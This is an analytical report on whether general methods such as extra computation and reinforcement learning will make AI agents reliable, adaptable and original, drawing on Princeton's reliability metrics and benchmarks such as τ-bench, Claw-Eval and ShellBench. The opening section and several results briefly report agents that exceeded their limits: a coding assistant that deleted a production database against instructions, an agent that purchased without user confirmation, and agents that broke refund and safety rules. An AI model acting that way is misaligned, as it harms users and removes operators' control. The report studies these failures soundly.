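# Will general methods make AI agents reliable, adaptable and original, or does each need targeted work?

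## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web browser or a company database, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Businesses use agents to change software, manage data and answer customers. Agents' scores on standard tests have risen quickly, but they still fail in real use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent, Operator, that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

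In February 2026 three of these researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University, announced their measurements in a blog post, *New Paper*. *New Paper* asks whether general methods, such as more computation per task and more reinforcement learning, will improve agents "across the board", or whether each dimension of "reliability, adaptability, originality, and so on" will take painstaking work of its own. If general methods are enough, agents' weaknesses should shrink together as companies spend more on computation. If they are not, progress depends on people finding each weakness, working out how to measure it and fixing it, and some weaknesses could outlast others by years.

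Reliability, adaptability and originality come from a longer list of limitations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. For the report behind that list, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with the institute's research unit. They wanted to know what still separated language models from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI able to automate most cognitive labour. AISI's summary of October 2025, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, lists eight limitations under six headings, which is probably why the Princeton researchers write of six barriers. Some headings concern kinds of task: those whose results are hard to check, those that take people a long time, and those in messy surroundings. In an example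 of the last kind, the AI company Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the business did not turn a profit. The other headings, reliability, adaptability and original insight, are qualities that an agent needs whatever the task.

Heitmann and colleagues found that much of the progress on these limitations had so far come from using more computation to train and run models. They expected this to continue but left open how much future progress would need new research ideas. However, AISI had largely interviewed experts who already believed that scaling up language models would suffice for AGI. It chose them because it wanted to study the barriers in a future where AGI comes fairly soon, and it warns that the report does not represent the full spectrum of opinion. The interviews therefore cannot be counted as evidence for scaling. The selection does make the list of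 weaknesses slightly more credible, since even people who expected scaling to work saw unsolved problems in all these areas.

### Scaffolds and general methods

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools and memory and runs the loop that feeds each result back to the model. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues used a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with tools for browsing the web, running code and working with files. For a simulated customer-service desk, they used a simpler scaffold that lists the available tools and carries out the model's calls. They caution that the same model could have a different reliability profile with a different scaffold, so a fault in an agent may lie in the scaffold rather than the model.

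Inference-time scaling means spending more computation while the agent is doing the task, without changing the model. The model may reason at greater length before it acts, attempt the task several times, or check its own work. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many tasks, an automatic check grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is correct, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker for mathematics, or sometimes another model. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

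According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, giving a model more computation at the time of use often seems more efficient than reinforcement learning for tasks the model can already solve with enough computation, while reinforcement learning can enable it to solve tasks that no amount of computation at the time of use would have. Both methods are general because nobody designed them for any one weakness and both gain from more computation.

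How far general methods can go depends on unsettled conditions. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* says current techniques might lead to AGI before 2030 if extra computation at the time of use keeps improving results, if developers find suitable rewards for tasks that are hard to check, or if skill at easily checked tasks carries over to harder-to-check ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers cannot reliably predict where diminishing returns to scaling will set in.

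Targeted work is training, data, software or measurement designed to reduce one named weakness. In an example they label speculative, Rabanser and colleagues suggest agents that try different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in deployment. The researchers write on the website that publishes their results, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that reliability needs attention "beyond capability scaling alone".

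### Reliability, adaptability and originality

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an agent's reliability, which concerns the nature of its failures, from its accuracy, which concerns how often it fails. They divide reliability into four parts, using a breakdown drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people.

Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. An airline agent is inconsistent if it approves the same refund request in only three of five runs under the same policy. Robustness means maintaining performance when wording, tools or conditions change. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust, even if it does well on a fixed test.

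Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results, and it includes calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent can have either without the other. If a code reviewer attaches 70% confidence to every bug it flags, and 70% of its flags are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an engineer decide which flags to double-check. Safety, the last part of reliability, here means only that the harm stays bounded when something goes wrong. Two file-management agents may both succeed on 80% of tasks but differ in safety, because one misplaces folders when it fails and the other permanently deletes shared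 documents.

Adaptability is learning from experience in a new setting and keeping what was learned. AISI describes it as "learning on the job", as when a new employee picks up what the role is for, how colleagues do things and which mistakes not to repeat. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three possible routes to this: learning from the text in front of the model, storing material between sessions with memory features, and changing the model's weights after release, which is still mostly confined to research. All have drawbacks. A model can work with only so much text at a time (its context window), and the UK government notes that retraining can make a model forget behaviour it had already learned. Some of AISI's interviewees thought AGI impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving through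 real-world experience after deployment.

Originality is producing ideas or results that are both new and valuable. AISI reported in 2025 that that year's agents for writing scientific papers generally recycled existing ideas or chased tangential, uninteresting hypotheses. The recycled ideas weren't new, and the tangential hypotheses, though possibly new, had little value. AISI also proposed signs of improvement to watch for, including AI-written papers in leading journals and a higher share of AI-generated hypotheses that hold up when tested.

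These qualities can conflict. A brainstorming tool that returns the same ideas every time is consistent but of little use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, makes its output more varied but less consistent when it is used. Training for consistency may also discourage the exploration that leads a model to new strategies. To improve all these qualities together, a general method would have to avoid this conflict, perhaps by producing agents that vary their approach while searching and keep it steady while carrying out a plan.

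### How repeated attempts reveal consistency

An average success rate doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. Two other measures help show this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents in simulated customer service. A customer needs the right answer every time, so an agent's ability to find it once in five tries doesn't help.

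Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks on average. The first has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.03%, so its pass@5 is 99.97%. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.8 to the fifth power, so its pass^5 is only 33%. The second agent always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Repeating a task never changes its result, so it scores 80% on both measures.

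Which agent is better depends on the job. If a verifier can pick out a successful attempt and failed attempts do little harm, the erratic agent is far more useful, since it almost always finds a solution within five tries. The steady agent is safer when each attempt sends a refund or alters a booking. Its operator can find out which 20 tasks it fails and hand them to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a *τ-bench* result in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all of eight attempts. The second figure would have been about 2% if the model had an independent 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. So it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

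To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs a task several times and looks at every possible group of k runs. Eight runs, for example, form 28 pairs. If six of the runs succeed, 15 pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%, and 27 pairs contain at least one, so pass@2 is 96%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on an agent's performance under repetition and pass^k as a lower bound.

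Pass^k still mixes consistency with ability, because an agent that always fails is consistent but scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compute outcome consistency. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the results. A task the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task it solves half the time counts as 0. Over many runs, the steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36.

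### Three claims that the debate mixes

People who argue over whether general methods "work" may be defending any of three claims:

1. General methods improve a given quality at all.
2. They improve it as fast as they improve average success.
3. They bring it to the level that unsupervised use needs.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. AISI's finding about computation supports the claim that general methods bring some improvement, but doesn't settle the other two. In the Princeton measurements, reliability rose only a little over 24 months of model releases while accuracy climbed. This counts against the claim of equal speed but doesn't refute the claim that general methods help. A quality that lags behind average success may still reach the level it needs later, and fast improvement doesn't guarantee that it will.

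The erratic agent shows how far apart the claims can be. Suppose general methods raise its success rate on every task from 80% to 90%. Its pass^5 rises from 33% to 59%, a larger gain than in average success. But about four in ten sets of five identical requests would still include at least one failure. At 99% success its pass^5 would be 95%, and at 99.9% it would be 99.5%.

Engineers measure reliability in "nines". A 99% success rate is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would automatically be consistent and calibrated. But they think that when an agent works alone in a high-stakes setting, how it fails matters until it reaches three to five nines, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own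 data would put agents at 100% reliability within three years. They reject that projection because they expect each nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before. Going from 90% to 99.999% would then take four times as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

They also argue that perfect accuracy will stay out of reach in practice because researchers keep designing harder tests. That argument is less persuasive for a company with a fixed job to fill. If an agent handles 99.999% of the company's own refund requests correctly, its score on next year's benchmark doesn't matter to the company. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on supervision. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

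Adaptability and originality have no accepted unit like the nine. AISI names tests of how well models use long records of past conversation, and would treat techniques that let a model update its own weights as an early sign of continual learning. But neither establishes how much adaptability a job requires. Rabanser and colleagues have a "hunch" that closer study of these areas will find more dimensions on which progress has been slow. Until someone does that work, the claim about sufficient levels is hard even to state for adaptability and originality.

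### Where general and targeted work overlap

Some methods can be seen as both general and targeted. AISI suggests that confident falsehoods may come partly from training objectives that reward confident claims. A developer could instead reward the model most when its stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. This method looks general because it is still reinforcement learning and could still use more tasks and more computation. But it is also targeted, because someone would have to notice the overconfidence and write a reward to correct it.

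Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination and consistency had improved little. They think this pattern suggests that developers deliberately trained for calibration, but they cannot confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. A believer in general methods could cite the improvement as a success for reinforcement learning, while a sceptic could cite it as evidence that targeted training can reduce a weakness.

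To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know whether calibration would have improved if nobody had tried to improve it. The amount of labour also matters. A single reward for honest uncertainty that worked in medicine, law and programming alike would be targeted by definition, but it would take far less work than a separate repair for each field, so "painstaking" would hardly describe it.

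## Has reliability risen along with capability?

Reliability has risen, but by less than accuracy, and some parts of it have barely improved. The main evidence is the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, who revised their February preprint for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The final version adds four newer models, corrects a faulty formula for consistency and closes loopholes that let agents look up the answers to test questions. Reliability still trails accuracy in the new results, partly because of how the researchers measure it.

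### How the Princeton researchers tested agents

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. The second is from the airline section of *τ-bench*, the customer-service test. The agent books, changes and cancels flights for a simulated customer, and a program compares the final booking database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

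Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with instructions reworded to sound like a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they made tools fail on a nominal 20% of calls, or changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

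The researchers used these runs to calculate twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The table uses scores from Princeton's public dashboard. It compares the average scores of the four least accurate agents, which got 17% to 44% of tasks right, with those of the four most accurate, which got 75% to 80% right.

| Metric | Calculation | Least accurate four | Most accurate four |
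|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over five runs | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of action types | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of action order | 1 minus the average share of edits that would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's | 0.70 | 0.72 |
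| Consistency of resource use | e^(−V), where V is the average relative spread in cost, time and number of calls | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
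| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, for tasks grouped by confidence | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence (0.5 is chance) | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (0 or 1) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.82 | 0.97 |
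| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, on tasks with a violation | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers use the Brier score for predictability because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. They report safety separately, since an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

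The February formula for outcome consistency, in Princeton University's *Methodology*, was meant to give partial credit for partial consistency. It divided the variation in an agent's results by the largest variation possible at that success rate, but its estimate of the variation was 25% too high with five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0, the same as one that succeeded twice. The agent with four successes now scores 0.36.

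On GAIA, the loopholes let agents open a file that held the correct answer, see the test's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. Looked-up answers would have inflated accuracy, so the final version is a safer basis for comparing accuracy with reliability.

### What improved and what did not

The least accurate agent on the dashboard has 16.7% accuracy and an overall reliability score of 0.69. The most reliable agent scores 0.87 and has 74.6% accuracy. The gains in reliability came mostly on *τ-bench*. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that *τ-bench*'s customer-service tasks allow only a narrow range of valid actions, whereas an agent on the open web has many more ways to go wrong. If so, an agent's reliability in a tightly controlled business process is weak evidence of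 how it will do on open-ended research.

Calibration and safety improved most. Earlier models often reported high confidence on tasks they then failed, while the stated confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is closer to their real success rate. Recent models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong, improved on *τ-bench* but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On *τ-bench*, most models' confidence was still about as useful as a random ordering of the tasks, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. So even well-calibrated confidence may not help a company decide which requests to pass to a person.

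Consistency changed little. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order, which the researchers take as a sign of weak planning. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a steadier order when running six older models ten times each on 19 tasks. Consistency of order averaged 0.87 there, against 0.58 to 0.78 on the Princeton dashboard, which calculates it in much the same way. Yagubyan's tasks took only two or three tool calls on average, which leaves little room for reordering.

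Some of this variation is harmless. In Yagubyan's test, the details that agents passed to tools, such as search terms and date formats, varied more than the order of the calls, but this had no clear effect on success. Changes in the sequence of tools mattered more, as models were right 90% of the time on tasks where their sequence was stable and 61% where it was not. Agents also lose points on the Princeton metrics for action types and order when they take different valid routes to the same result, so a low score on these metrics is less worrying than a low score for outcomes.

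Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They had no significant advantage in consistency on *τ-bench* or in predictability on GAIA.

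The results may somewhat understate how consistent reasoning models are. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, to limit randomness. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, so the researchers ran those at their makers' defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so the extra randomness could hide some progress in consistency.

Agents already scored near the maximum for robustness to tool failures and changed formats, but wording still mattered. Scores for reworded instructions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. The tool failure test was quite mild, which may explain why rewording did more damage than broken tools.

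### Do the metrics mostly restate accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues define their twelve metrics separately from accuracy and describe them as "independent of raw accuracy", but scores on several of them still correlate with accuracy.

Outcome consistency is the clearest case. If an agent has the same success rate, p, on every task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises the score from 0.04 to 0.64, even if nobody has worked on consistency. For a weak agent, a higher success rate can lower the score, which falls from 0.64 to 0 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

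The dashboard shows roughly this U shape. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the four most accurate score 0.81 to 0.87. A flat trend over two years can therefore hide a fall followed by a rise. If the pattern holds, further gains in accuracy should also raise outcome consistency, which favours the view that general methods will help.

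The number of runs also affects the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its average score will be 0.2. In general, the expected score over K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the agent's chance of success. With five runs, this shrinks true differences between agents by a fifth, which makes progress look a little smaller. The researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate what would happen over many more.

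Predictability depends on accuracy too. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when its accuracy does, even if it gets no better at judging when it is wrong. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, scores 0.80 for calibration, 0.54 for discrimination and 0.81 for the Brier score. An equally accurate agent that always claimed 100% confidence would score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.80.

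The same effect could explain much of the improvement in calibration. An agent that reported 82% confidence on every task would have a calibration score of 0.35 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.93 at 74.6%. The real agents with those accuracies score 0.36 and 0.93. The match is worse for three agents with 79% to 80% accuracy, which score 0.80 to 0.85, while the hypothetical agent would score at least 0.97. Still, calibration can rise a lot without deliberate training for it, and agents may simply have become accurate enough to justify the confidence they already expressed.

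Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But ten more percentage points of accuracy go with only about 0.03 more reliability. One reason is that robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was high from the start and had little room to rise. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a perfect score agents have covered, and by that measure reliability lags only slightly behind accuracy. Between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one, the shortfall shrinks by 70% for accuracy, from 83 to 25 percentage points, and by 58% for reliability, from 0.31 to 0.13.

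These figures give some support to the view that measuring reliability separately is redundant because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that it would be redundant if agents were perfectly accurate, but today's agents are far from that, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The dashboard also supports this reply. Three agents have accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.73 and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency of the three has the highest overall reliability, because it does better on other metrics. So although accuracy predicts the overall score well, a company that needs one particular kind of reliability still has to measure that kind.

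All of this evidence comes from two tests. One has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

### Why tool failures look harmless in one test and harmful in another

Eight of the 15 Princeton agents, including the least accurate one, have a perfect score for fault robustness. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a much less reassuring result with *Claw-Eval*, a test first released in April 2026. They tested 14 models on 300 tasks, three times each. The largest group, 161 tasks, involves office work with simulated services such as email, calendars and customer databases. For three of the models, they repeated these office tasks while making 20%, 40% or 60% of calls to the services fail.

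The failures hardly changed the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but the share they completed all three times (pass^3) fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best. Its pass^3 fell from about 71% without failures to 56.5% at the highest failure rate, while its pass@3 fell by only about four points.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ in how many failures reach the agent. In the Princeton test, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. With a failure rate set at 20%, the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls. In *Claw-Eval*, the agent has to handle failed calls itself. At the 20% setting, 14% of calls return an error and another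 6% are just slow.

*Claw-Eval* also penalises failures more directly. If the agent breaks no safety rule, 80% of its score on a task depends on completing the work and 20% on recovering from errors. It needs 75% to pass. An agent that meets no errors automatically gets the full 20%, so it can pass by completing 69% of the work, while one that meets errors and recovers from none has to complete 94%.

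Finally, Princeton compares average accuracy, which changes less than pass^3. Suppose tool failures lower an agent's chance of success from 90% to 85% on every attempt. Princeton's fault robustness would be 0.94, close to perfect. Pass@3 would fall only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but pass^3 would fall from 73% to 61%.

This is partly good news for businesses. In the Princeton setup, a few lines of retry code, a small piece of targeted work, would handle nine out of ten temporary failures before they reached the model.

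Retrying doesn't help when the information is ambiguous or contradictory. In one *Claw-Eval* task, the agent gets an email asking it to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people with that name. The agent should ask which one to notify. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts because they picked one and sent the message. In another task, where the to-do list and the calendar conflict, no model passed once.

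Ye and colleagues also sorted, by type of fault, 648 cases in which a model failed an office task on all three attempts. The most common fault, in 22% of cases, was acting on an assumption without reading the available data. Wrong details in a tool call, poor content, misread instructions and stopping too early each accounted for 14% to 18%. Because no fault dominated, no single repair would fix most of the failures. Agents might need many separate repairs, or a more capable model might make fewer mistakes of every kind.

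Some evidence on that comes from three newer models that the researchers ran on the same tasks, without injected failures:

| Model | Solved at least once in three (pass@3) | Solved all three times (pass^3) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |
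| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |

Every newer model solves more tasks all three times than its predecessor, so reliability in this sense is rising. But the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries (pass@3) rose faster in each case, which widened the gap between the two measures. An agent that has only recently become able to solve a task will often solve it only some of the time, so the wider gap may be a side effect of fast progress. It is harder to tell from two models per company whether agents later come to solve those tasks consistently.

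*Claw-Eval* gives a reason for caution about the safety improvement that Princeton reported. The Princeton team relied on a language model to spot broken rules. Ye and colleagues compared such a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with a system that adds exact checks against the services' logs. Across 14 models, the judge missed 37 of the 96 safety violations that the fuller system caught. In a smaller comparison, giving the judge the logs didn't help, because it still failed to apply the rules exactly. The Princeton judge was a different model on different tasks, but its counts of violations may well be too low.

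### Results from late 2026

The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026. Two tests published in November cover later models, but neither repeats Princeton's full set of measurements, so they can't show whether its trend continued.

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, in workspaces with messy files and conflicting data sources. The tasks follow patterns in real, anonymised use of AI (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of the cost.

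*ShellBench* also helps address a limitation of the Princeton study, which used only one scaffold for each set of tasks. Ewington-Pitsos compared five scaffolds and found that average success ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, with little difference in safety. The OpenClaw Foundation launched the test and makes the scaffold that ranked first, but the margin is too small for this to matter much. Scaffolds with similar averages could still differ in consistency.

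In its coverage of *ShellBench*, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had 75% accuracy in one test, which dropped to 49% when the test was "repeated two more times". Repeating a test shouldn't make an agent that much worse. The figures make more sense as pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) and pass^3 (the share solved all three times), since the agent's average of 62.5% lies between them. If this inference is right, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 100 tasks every time, never solved 25 and was inconsistent on the other 26. To reach its average, it would have to pass about half of its attempts at those 26 tasks, which is plausible. If it had instead had an independent 62.5% chance on every attempt, its pass@3 would have been 95% and its pass^3 only 24%. Its results would therefore be consistent on most of these everyday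 tasks, but would vary between attempts on about a quarter of them.

According to Rubio-Licht, the agent left out something important in 51% of the failures, and in 87% of those cases it had already collected the missing information. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 2,589 of 26,151 otherwise correct runs, about one in ten, broke a safety rule. That figure includes weaker models as well as the leading ones.

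The other November test suggests that the best models can outscore others by being more consistent. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, such as estimating the weight of a protein from a laboratory photograph. An agent gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three runs. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 45%, although it and GPT-6 Astra each answered around three-quarters of the questions correctly in at least one run.

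Those two models can solve about the same number of questions, but GPT-6 Astra gets far more of them right on every attempt. So models of similar ability can differ in consistency. In *Claw-Eval*, by contrast, newer models improved mainly in what they could solve at least once. We can't tell from the scores alone whether GPT-6 Astra's advantage came from more computation or from training aimed at consistency.

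## Does more computation per task make agents more reliable?

Extra computation removes many of the errors that an agent makes on some attempts but not others, but it does much less to reduce errors that the agent repeats every time. How much it helps also depends on whether anyone can undo a failed attempt.

A developer can use extra computation in four main ways. The model can reason for longer before it answers. It can answer several times and return the most common answer, called majority voting. A verifier can compare several finished attempts and choose the best. Or the agent can check each attempt as it finishes and try again if the check fails. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn against treating such methods as interchangeable, because they fail in different ways. Longer reasoning continues a single line of thought, so the model has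 to notice its own early mistakes. Separate attempts each start afresh, but the system then needs a way to choose among the answers.

### Voting removes random errors and entrenches systematic ones

Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If it answers five times and takes the majority answer, the chance that at least three attempts are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 94%. On a question that the agent gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With eleven attempts, the figures are 99% and 25%. Voting makes the agent settle more consistently on the answer it gives most often, which reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

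It also makes the agent more consistent in both cases. On the 40% question, the agent is now wrong more often, but its Princeton score for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², rises from 0.04 to 0.13, so a company that tracked only consistency would see an improvement.

The two agents compared earlier both had an average success rate of 80%. Voting would help only the erratic one, because the steady one gives the same wrong answers every time.

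Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because the wrong votes may split. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 10% chance of going to each of six wrong ones, the right answer will almost always win given enough votes. It will usually lose if one wrong answer is more likely to get each vote than the right one.

Hariri and colleagues measured how much voting helps by collecting 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics questions from 20 model configurations. The most accurate, a fairly small open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, was right on 75.6% of single attempts. For 91.7% of the questions, the right answer appeared at least once among the 80 attempts. But voting over all 80 raised accuracy only to 78.3%, a gain of 2.7 percentage points for 80 times the computation. Always picking the right answer when it appeared would have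 gained 16.1 points.

Averaging has the same limitation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which repeats on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. Averaging up to 32 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at hard science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias.

Some recent agents make many errors that recur across attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 13 agents attempted each task three times. On the tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so a vote among the attempts would have included few correct answers.

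### A checker's mistakes limit what retries can achieve

A verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once, which voting can't, but it may also accept wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until an answer passes. If the agent solves the task on 60% of attempts, the verifier accepts 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so the final answer is right about 94% of the time. If the agent solves the task on only 10% of attempts, the verifier accepts 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so the final answer is right only about 53% of the time.

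The limit on final accuracy is p ÷ (p + f(1 − p)), where p is the agent's success rate and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more retries can't raise the limit, but a stricter checker can. On the 10% task, a checker that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would raise the final accuracy from 53% to 92%. To match the 94% accuracy on the easier task, it would have to accept fewer than one in 130 wrong answers.

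Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit in programming. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of coding problems as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, many weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had.

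The researchers also found that when a wrong answer does harm, as when a bug reaches customers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the computation was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. In the example above, 10 accepted answers to the 10% task are right for every 9 that are wrong. If a wrong answer costs a company more than about 1.1 times what a right one earns, the company would do better not to use the agent for that task.

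The models in that study are now old, and its checkers were tests written by people. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also cites work in which smaller models sometimes beat much larger ones with a similar amount of computation, so the study's results don't mean that a small model always loses. The formula still applies to any checker that makes mistakes, whatever the age of the model. Proof checkers for mathematics are the main exception, because they don't accept false proofs.

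Without a perfect checker, selection still misses many correct answers. In a second experiment, Hariri and colleagues had a language model score 80 attempts at each of 186 newer competition problems without seeing the right answers. The attempts came from two open models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. At least one attempt was correct for 73% to 95% of the problems, but accuracy after selection was 8 to 16 percentage points lower. A cruder method, always choosing the attempt whose words the model had rated most probable on average, reduced the accuracy of the Qwen3 model in the first experiment from 75.6% on single attempts to 65.8% with 80 to choose from.

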